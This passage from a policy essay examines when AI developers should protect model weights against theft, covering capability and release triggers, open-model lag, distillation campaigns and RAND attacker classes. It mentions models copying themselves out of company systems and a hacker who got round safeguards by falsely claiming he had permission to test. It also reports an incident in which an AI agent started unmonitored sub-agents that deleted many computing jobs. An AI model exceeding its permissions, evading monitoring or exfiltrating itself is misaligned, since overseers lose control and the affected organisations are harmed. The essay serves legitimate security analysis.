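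The capability rule had some effect. OpenAI tightened its security because of what Astra could do, several weeks before it was ready to release the model. A rule triggered by release would not have required the tighter security so early.

Whether OpenAI kept to its rule is debatable. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls, and the large run restarted four days before the company declared the model Critical. OpenAI's announcements describe its new controls but don't set out a standard that outsiders could check, though the company could reply that those controls were the Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August.

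Theft also gets little attention in the 1 September announcement. OpenAI names two ways Astra could cause severe harm through hacking: malicious people could use it, or it could act without authorisation. The protections OpenAI describes against malicious users are mainly refusals, filters and monitoring, none of which would stop a thief.

### The EU's approach

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, covers the whole period in which anyone could steal a model. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it sets a security goal naming the attackers it intends to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The developer must also consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do.

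The developer then protects the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. It also treats a model that copies itself out of the company's systems as an insider threat. Google DeepMind likewise notes that securing the weights guards against a model that tries to copy itself. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law.

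The end of training doesn't trigger any new requirements under the code. But the developer should already have suitable protection in place by then, because it has to consider the abilities it expects its models to have.

### Learning what a model can do after it exists

The main practical problem with capability thresholds is that developers often learn a model has crossed one only after its weights exist. Astra's weights were already on OpenAI's computers when the company reached its conclusion in August.

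A dangerous model remains poorly protected for as long as it takes to notice the danger and then improve security. Good tests can cut the time needed to notice the danger to a few days, but improving security can take months, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. Even a perfect test on the last day of training would therefore come too late if the developer started improving security only then.

Developers can deal with this by leaving a safety margin, so that a warning comes while the model is still fairly harmless. Under its early policy, for example, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. It tested whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and wanted its tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

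Suppose the danger starts at 600 units, so the warning tests should go off from 100 units upwards. If the company tests at every fourfold increase, its last test before the danger point falls between 150 and 600 units, so it always gets a warning and can improve its security before going further.

A safety margin works only if danger grows fairly smoothly with effective compute and the company knows roughly where it starts. Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one area to give the sixfold margin, and admitted that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. It dropped the fixed sixfold figure in October 2024. The company considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving smoothly. A jump like the later one to Mythos Preview could use up a margin quickly.

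Google DeepMind has a looser version of the same idea. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the dangerous level, which are supposed to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The company can test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. It treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

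A developer can also take precautions when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with Astra. This seems like the right rule for preventing theft, since nobody can recall stolen weights.

The drawback is that capability tests are becoming less informative. Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering gains by the time it assessed Model 2. If developers cannot rule out dangerous abilities in any new leading model, the capability rule will require strong security for all such models, and developers will have to arrange it before training.

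### Developers that set their own thresholds

The companies that have to meet these thresholds also write them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes gave outsiders more influence, such as one in April 2026 that let the trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews of its risk reports. Others loosened the company's requirements, such as the one that excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it must guard against.

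A July 2026 revision to Anthropic's threshold for automated research is particularly unsuited to judging the risk of theft. A model can cross the threshold by helping to double the pace of AI progress. The company clarified that a model would not meet this test if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. That may be a reasonable way to judge whether progress is accelerating out of control, but a thief cares about what the model can do, and a model that prevented a slowdown at its developer would be well worth stealing. The threshold's other test, whether models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, would catch only the most extreme cases.

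Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Some flexibility is necessary, because a threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing. The worry is that a company can revise a threshold just as it becomes burdensome to meet.

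The companies have accepted only limited outside auditing, which is the obvious remedy. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not judge the results. Google DeepMind makes its decisions internally. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security level but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

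Auditors can probably check security more easily than thresholds. They can hire a skilled team to try to steal the weights and see how far it gets, but they have no comparable way to settle what level of danger is too high. An attempted theft is still a limited test, because a hired team has far fewer resources than an OC5 attacker.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes going beyond voluntary audits. He wants the law to require outside testing of the largest models for four kinds of danger, including hacking and biological weapons. He also wants it to require strong security standards for model weights, with regular attempts to break in as a test.

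### Commitments that depend on rivals

Google DeepMind thinks its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose four developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen within a year. The chance that thieves get at least one model is 59%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, the overall chance falls only to 50%. If all four do so, it falls to 8%.

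The argument is much weaker for a developer that is ahead. If nobody else has a comparable model, cutting the risk from 20% to 2% removes nine tenths of the danger. A leading developer therefore has good reason to improve its security even if others don't, at least until they catch up.

Anthropic has committed to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic has committed to match or exceed those measures, delaying development if necessary.

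Neither commitment covers what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then be free to continue with security below the SL4 it recommends, although it says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Its pretraining delay in November 2026 suggests it sometimes will.

Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap. It lets the company judge a model's security adequate if that security matches what other models with similar abilities have. If every developer reasons this way, they can all stay below the recommended security level while waiting for someone else to improve theirs first.

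OpenAI's exception is better designed. The safeguards apply by default, and OpenAI can relax them only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released or developed a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. This can still lead to weaker standards, but the developer must first show that the exception applies. A legal requirement like the one Amodei proposes would be stronger, because it would also bind careless companies.

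### When the required security is missing

A capability rule implies that a developer that expects its next model to need SL4 but has only SL3 should not train that model yet. This is very close to METR's position. OpenAI has moved further in this direction since August. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run.

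A model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected is harder to deal with, because its weights already exist. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face incident. Deactivation alone does not protect the weights, and none of the three companies promises to delete a model that it cannot protect well enough.

The two views still differ about ordinary models. A trigger at the end of training would require a test and a decision for each model above some cut-off, while a capability rule lets the developer skip both if it has good reason to expect nothing dangerous. Under both views, a developer whose security is too weak for a model would not start the training run or, if the weights already exist, would delete them or keep them offline until the security is ready.

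## The case for keeping release as the main trigger

Google DeepMind allows itself to delay safeguards against misuse until outsiders get access to a model, even a dangerous one. Supporters of a release trigger would also delay most other precautions until then. They can accept that theft is harmful and still think it is a poor reason to bring the release review forward.

Most precautions at release restrict users but not thieves, so a developer worried about theft should improve its security instead. Early precautions also delay a model's benefits, including those for people who defend computer networks. A thief may gain little that isn't soon available elsewhere, because outsiders can download comparable models, copy a model's abilities from its answers, or learn its developer's know-how.

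### Locks or an earlier review

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model and can spare a team for a month. If the developer is worried about theft, the team should work on securing the weights, because few of the usual release precautions would hinder a thief.

| Precaution at release | Effect on a customer | Effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Block many dangerous requests | None, because the thief runs the model without them |
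| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | Make misuse riskier and easier to stop | None |
| Training the model to refuse | The customer has to find a way round the refusals | Small, because further training removes them |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The developer learns what to block | None directly, but the developer learns how well to guard the weights |
| A decision not to release | No access | None, unless the developer also deletes the weights or takes them offline |

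Some customers get round these precautions too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. A criminal who can do this as a paying customer has little reason to steal the weights.

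The stronger a developer's release safeguards are, the more a thief gains by avoiding them. In 2026 Z.AI tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable by collecting the model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Z.AI gave up because Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Z.AI's employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which they thought were less well guarded. Someone with Fable's weights could have used the abilities that Z.AI failed to copy.

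The risk of theft is therefore little reason to finish the filters and account checks by the end of training, but it does favour early security and early tests to decide which security measures are needed. A supporter of the release trigger could reply that security is an everyday duty and needs no trigger, but the timing of Anthropic's security effort in April 2026 suggests that developers need one in practice.

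### What early precautions would delay

A model that is good at hacking is also useful for defence, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, says that Mythos can scan large amounts of code much faster than before and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos Preview.

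Some people think that limiting access to such a model makes everyone less safe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reports that some security experts and open-source developers wanted every defender to have Mythos, not just the partners Anthropic had chosen. Open-weight models have already helped in at least one emergency. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's models broke in.

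Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI might favour attackers, at least in the short term. If those experts are right, a delay would still harm defenders, but less than Delangue's argument implies.

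The delay would depend on which precaution the developer brings forward. Suppose it runs a full four-week review straight after training. Customers may not have to wait any longer for the model, because the developer would have run the review before release anyway. Its own staff would have to wait the four weeks, and it might have to repeat some tests if it changed the model afterwards. Security work can continue while the model is in use, so it need not delay anything unless the developer waits to use the model until the work is finished.

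Release-level precaution is a greater burden for models that the developer never meant to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because the whole review is then extra work. The burden is greatest if the developer holds back a finished model. Anthropic compromised by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, which preserved part of the benefit but left out smaller organisations. Delay is therefore a strong argument against withholding models but a weak one against testing and guarding them early.

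### Models that anyone can download

Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", because open-weight models are already good enough for ordinary hacking and are improving quickly. He wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and in that world stealing Mythos 5 would gain a thief nothing.

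How close that world is depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this lag. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. CAISI matched its general ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

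| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
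| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the gap has since widened. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to be perpetually catching up, but warns against relying on a single figure because it hides which abilities they lack.

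Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. If the safeguards on Fable 5's public product affected its score, GLM-5.3's lead may be a poor measure of what Fable's weights can do.

Open models can still do a lot of harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and work out how to attack the underlying flaws. It produced working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, so a criminal does not need a stolen model for this kind of attack.

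Developers also keep releasing open models. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights at the end of the month. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. Each release like this lowers the value of the closed models that thieves might already have stolen.

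A lag of four to seven months nevertheless understates the lead a thief could gain. It runs from the release of a closed model to the release of a similar open one, but a thief can steal the weights before the closed model is released. Anthropic had checkpoints of Mythos Preview in February 2026, about two months before outsiders got access. If an equivalent open model came six or seven months after that access, a thief who took a good late checkpoint in February would have had a lead of eight or nine months.

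The lag is also useful to defenders. AISI describes it as time to prepare, when people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar abilities without safeguards. A theft would end that time early for whoever the thief attacked, and for everyone if the thief posted the weights.

### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, can also give developers some of a rival model's abilities without stealing its weights. They often distill their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run, but they can also distill a rival's hosted model without permission.

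On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting data from US AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports the agencies' finding that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The advisory said the Chinese government was likely aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

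Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the largest such campaign it has measured. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba instructed Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer and used the results to help train its Qwen models. Anthropic counted another 23 million exchanges by Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

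These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much the other companies' models improved. But Anthropic's research suggests the gains can be large even with fewer exchanges than these. It found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the resulting model, so it can be as unguarded as a stolen one.

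Distillation is still a poor substitute for the weights. The agencies' list includes the makers of several of the best open models, and those models remained months behind in 2026 despite the copying. Anthropic has also made copying harder by showing users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original. Stealing the weights would make distillation much easier, because the thief could read all the reasoning and collect as many answers as their chips could produce, and Anthropic would have no accounts to ban.

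A developer also cannot distil a model without access to it. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public. Release is therefore a sensible trigger for precautions against distillation. But this lack of access weakens the case for waiting until release to guard against theft, because when nobody outside the company can use a model, other developers cannot distil it instead of stealing it.

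### Leaked know-how

Know-how can leak before release. In their July 2026 study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to obtain it, in nine groups, ranging from bribery and hacked accounts to reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts took part in the study, and those at its workshop worried most about people, including employees who let something slip in conversation or in a conference talk. They rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems.

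The rewards of stealing training methods can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that estimate, a developer whose methods are eight months out of date needs twice the computing power to get the same result, so stealing the newer methods would halve its cost of training.

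The list doesn't show that weights are safe by comparison. Only six of the 44 methods are specific to know-how, and the other 38 come from the earlier RAND framework for weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat suitable security for the weights as a starting point for protecting know-how, so a company that neglects to secure its weights can't expect to protect its know-how.

Leaked know-how is also slower to use than stolen weights, since someone has to train a model with it first, so it can't replace the weights for anyone who wants a dangerous model right away. A criminal group without thousands of chips could only sell the know-how.

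### Why anyone would steal the weights

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee goes through the possible motives for theft and finds several weak. The source is a short, informal blog post with no data, but most of its reasoning is easy to check.

Thieves would struggle to make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and can serve customers more cheaply. They would learn the model's architecture from the weights but little about how the developer trained it. They might sell a copy to another government for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts that the weights would be worth so much if open models were only a couple of months behind. People who believe in open-source AI might post stolen weights online for ideological reasons. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to do so, partly because revealing that they had stolen an American model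 would harm them diplomatically.

The remaining motives seem stronger. A thief could remove the model's refusals and use it for surveillance or weapons development. The model might also copy itself out of the company, and its reasons for leaving would not depend on whether similar models were available elsewhere.

Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would have decent value to a thief if it could speed up AI research. He gives the hypothetical example of a model that OpenAI uses internally to make research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal it, use it in its own labs and overtake the United States much more easily.

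How much a thief gains from stealing such a model depends heavily on how much the model speeds up research. Suppose the thief gets it four months before it could have had an equivalent. If the model makes research five times as fast, the thief does 20 months of research in those four months and gains 16 months. If the model makes research only a fifth faster, the thief does 4.8 months of research and gains less than a month. This ignores shortages of chips and of anything else that AI can't speed up, so the 16-month figure in particular is probably too high. Still, a lag that is harmless today could matter a great deal once models do most of the research.

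Banerjee's analysis therefore supports the release trigger for ordinary models already on sale, where a thief would get a few months' advantage at best, but counts against it for a powerful model that its developer uses only internally.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

A thief also needs enough computing power to make the theft worthwhile. The leading US companies don't publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need 35 of them to hold the weights, or about 40 to leave some memory for running the model.

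If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 40 of them cost about $1 million a year. A crime syndicate in RAND's OC3 class, which can spend up to $1 million on one operation, might barely be able to afford this, though it would also have to pay for the theft. The thief could lower the cost by storing each weight in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. Newer chips also have more memory, so a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips could hold the compressed model.

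One running copy can handle many requests at once, which is enough for some crimes. At Anthropic's advertised price, AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 per attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so $1 million pays for nearly 12,000 attempts. A thief's costs would differ because it would lack Anthropic's economies of scale but would not pay Anthropic's profit margin. Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle for a lone hacker but not for an organised group that wants to attack companies.

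Automated AI research needs far more hardware. An organisation with 10,000 H100s could run 250 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, but it would have no chips left for the experiments those copies designed. Only states and large companies have enough hardware to do both. These include the companies that Anthropic and the US agencies accuse of distillation, since anyone who can train a model like Kimi K3 can also run one.

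Hardware requirements also fall over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier. But by the time a lone hacker could run the equivalent of a stolen model at home, the theft would no longer matter much.

### How much Mythos was worth stealing

The dispute over Mythos Preview is a good test of whether a thief gains anything that isn't soon available elsewhere. Anthropic thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for a general release, but sceptics thought the company was exaggerating and that cheaper models could do much the same.

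The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from AISLE, a security company (unrelated to AISI). Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE gave small open-weight models the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos, and the models recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concludes that the advantage lies more in the system experts build around a model than in the model itself. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* adds that AISLE later found three more flaws in FreeBSD, an operating system Anthropic had already scanned with Mythos.

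But AISLE's models had an easier task than Mythos. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* points out that AISLE told its models which parts of the code to look at, described the kind of flaw and gave them hints. Mythos had to search whole programs. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding a weak point among millions of lines of code and then verifying that an attack on it works. AISLE also sells AI security systems, so it has a commercial reason to think the system matters more than the model, just as Anthropic has one to talk up Mythos.

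Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and took a position between the two sides. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. The model's advantage in finding them was much less clear, because the companies using it to look for flaws had also sharply increased their spending on the search.

So Anthropic and AISLE could both be largely right. A skilled team with a good system could already find many of the same flaws with open models, so stealing Mythos would have helped it less with finding flaws than with turning them into working attacks. The theft would also have helped less skilled people. A person quoted by Insurance Journal noted that Mythos could find more with a weaker prompt than earlier models could, which lowers the barrier to entry.

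Mythos Preview is seven months ahead of the trend for the best models, and its lead over open models is longer because they follow some months behind that trend. If they stay four to seven months behind it, they would match Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after its launch. This is a crude projection, and distillation from newer models could shorten the wait. It does fit the estimate of Anthropic's own staff, who, according to a security executive quoted by Nolan, expected such abilities to be broadly available in six to 18 months.

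Sceptics also point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some comfort, but OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and could monitor it, so the launch is weak evidence about what would happen if someone had an unguarded copy of Mythos. AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit systems with weak security, and many organisations still have such systems.

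The claim that a thief gains little seems wrong for this one model in 2026, at least for exploiting flaws. It is more plausible for an ordinary new model that follows the trend, especially if its developer releases it soon after training. The exceptions are a problem for a release trigger because they are the models most worth stealing.

### If the other routes close

Thieves have less reason to break in while easier options exist, which may help explain why nobody has confirmed a theft of weights from the leading closed developers. But companies and governments are trying to close off those options. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to verify their identity and blocks requests that it links to distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale"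 copying. The three agencies' advisory followed in September.

When Fable's safeguards hindered Z.AI, it turned to models it thought were easier to copy. If every leading model became as hard to distil as Fable, some companies would probably accept being further behind, and others, or the governments backing them, would have more reason to steal the weights. The same would happen if the makers of open models stopped publishing their best ones. A developer that relies on thieves having easier options should therefore secure its weights better before it closes those options, or at the latest while doing so.

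## How likely theft is now

The three views differ partly because they make different assumptions about how likely theft is. METR's argument for early precaution depends on the risk being serious, while the case for waiting until release is much stronger if theft is rare. There is no reliable estimate of the probability. The evidence consists of a RAND study of what attackers can do, a short public record of leaks and break-ins, some assessments of developers' security, and signs that states want the models.

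### What experts think attackers can do

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, six worked on information security for governments, and six were prominent in the security industry. The others were specialists in insider threats and AI experts who had left leading AI companies. The researchers used the interviews and published sources to compile 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts testified that someone had used it in secret, or if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.

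| Category | Number of methods | What it covers | Did the experts agree on feasibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting flaws in software | Largely |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Obtaining passwords and keys, or extending the access they give | Largely |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that checks who may enter | Largely |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding less protected copies or ways in | Largely |
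| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in AI software, or copying a model through its answers | They agreed that it was very uncertain |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching computers with no outside connection | No |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover | No |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through the developer's suppliers | No |
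| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, or getting an agent hired | No |

The researchers then asked how feasible each method was for each of the five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They showed the experts draft scores, collected corrections, and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, mainly those whose scores they thought were wrong. RAND's final scores therefore reflect the rough centre of the experts' opinions, not a calculated average.

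A score estimates how likely a single operation, using one method, is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) security. This is much narrower than the chance that somebody steals a model. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. Leading AI developers have better security than SL1, and most thefts would take several steps. A theft that takes four steps succeeds 6% of the time if the thief has a 50% chance at each step, and 41% of the time if the chance is 80%. But an attacker can try more than once, which raises the overall risk.

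According to the study, eight of the methods are probably out of reach for amateurs, professional criminals and insiders, but feasible for states. A developer that reliably stops criminals may therefore still be vulnerable to states. The experts agreed much less about state attackers than about weaker ones, particularly over how easily states can draw on large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. The study is therefore least reliable on the attackers who matter most for the best models. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

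RAND warned that it might be underestimating the threat. Most of the sophisticated groups that break into networks for long periods stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state can also reuse tools it has already built at little cost, so the full cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to whether the state would carry it out. And the scores describe what was feasible in 2024, when AI could do much less of an attacker's work.

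### Leaks and break-ins on record

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since.

In the two leaks that RAND counted, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. Meta had shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for them, and in March 2023 someone posted the files online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of Mistral's models. These leaks are good evidence that weights are hard to contain once many people hold them, but little evidence of how hard it is to steal weights that a company keeps to itself.

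Thieves and intruders have taken other things from companies that build or host leading models.

| When | Who was responsible | What they got | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | Hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres | US prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Early 2023 | A hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging | Details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work | OpenAI told its staff in April 2023, and the press revealed it in July 2024 |
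| November 2023 to January 2024 | Russian state hackers | Email of Microsoft's senior executives and other staff | Microsoft noticed after more than a month and announced it a week later |
| April 2026 | Contractors working for Anthropic's suppliers | Use of Mythos Preview and other models for about two weeks | Anthropic received an outside tip |

None of these people is known to have taken weights. The hacker at OpenAI reportedly did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. This is mild evidence that keeping weights separate from ordinary office systems helps, at least against similar attackers.

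Ding's case is more worrying because he worked at the company and copied files for about a year. Someone with similar access to weights would need far less skill than a hacker, though they would have to move much more data than Ding did.

The Microsoft breach matters because developers don't keep all their weights on their own premises. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where customers could use Claude Opus 4.6. A state that got deep enough into one of those companies might be able to steal Claude's weights without attacking Anthropic. Reading executives' email falls far short of that, but the breach shows that state hackers have succeeded against a company that now hosts Anthropic's models.

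### Why the lack of a known theft proves little

Because copying leaves the original weights in place, a developer will notice a theft only if someone is monitoring the right system at the time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises the company's account of two incidents that show how monitoring can fail. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff discovered the agents because of this damage, which an intruder who only copied files would not have caused.

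In the other incident, Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, for all traffic from its human feedback contractors. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached human reviewers. Neither incident involved access to weights, which Anthropic may well monitor more closely. But the two incidents make it hard to assume that a developer would know about every serious failure within days.

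A developer that discovers a theft may not announce it. The news would embarrass the company, worry its investors and invite regulation, and it might also help the thief. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 break-in, but the public didn't learn of it for more than a year. The company reportedly saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no customer information and seemed to have no links to a foreign government. That decision was defensible, but other companies could reason the same way about more serious breaches.

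The lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence against some kinds of theft than others. An activist who posts weights online reveals the theft, and a criminal who demands a ransom at least tells the victim. A state that wants the model for its own use has good reason to keep the theft secret.

Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a certain kind of thief has already stolen a leading model at 50%. If four out of five such thefts would be public by now, the lack of any known case should lower that estimate to about 17%. If only one in ten would be public, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that activists and extortionists have not succeeded, but very weak evidence that states have not.

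### How well developers protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3.

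Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about risk. She thinks they could do much more and that the law should require it. RAND thanked her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 study, so her view is not completely independent of RAND's.

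The ratings may be unreliable because they come from anonymous sources and Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic also objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This objection is fair. An outsider cannot see most of what protects a weight file, so RAND may have rated the company too low, though it may also have missed hidden weaknesses and rated the company too high.

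Anthropic's own documents support the main conclusion. The February risk report says that the company's ASL-3 protections do not cover three groups:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new kinds of attack
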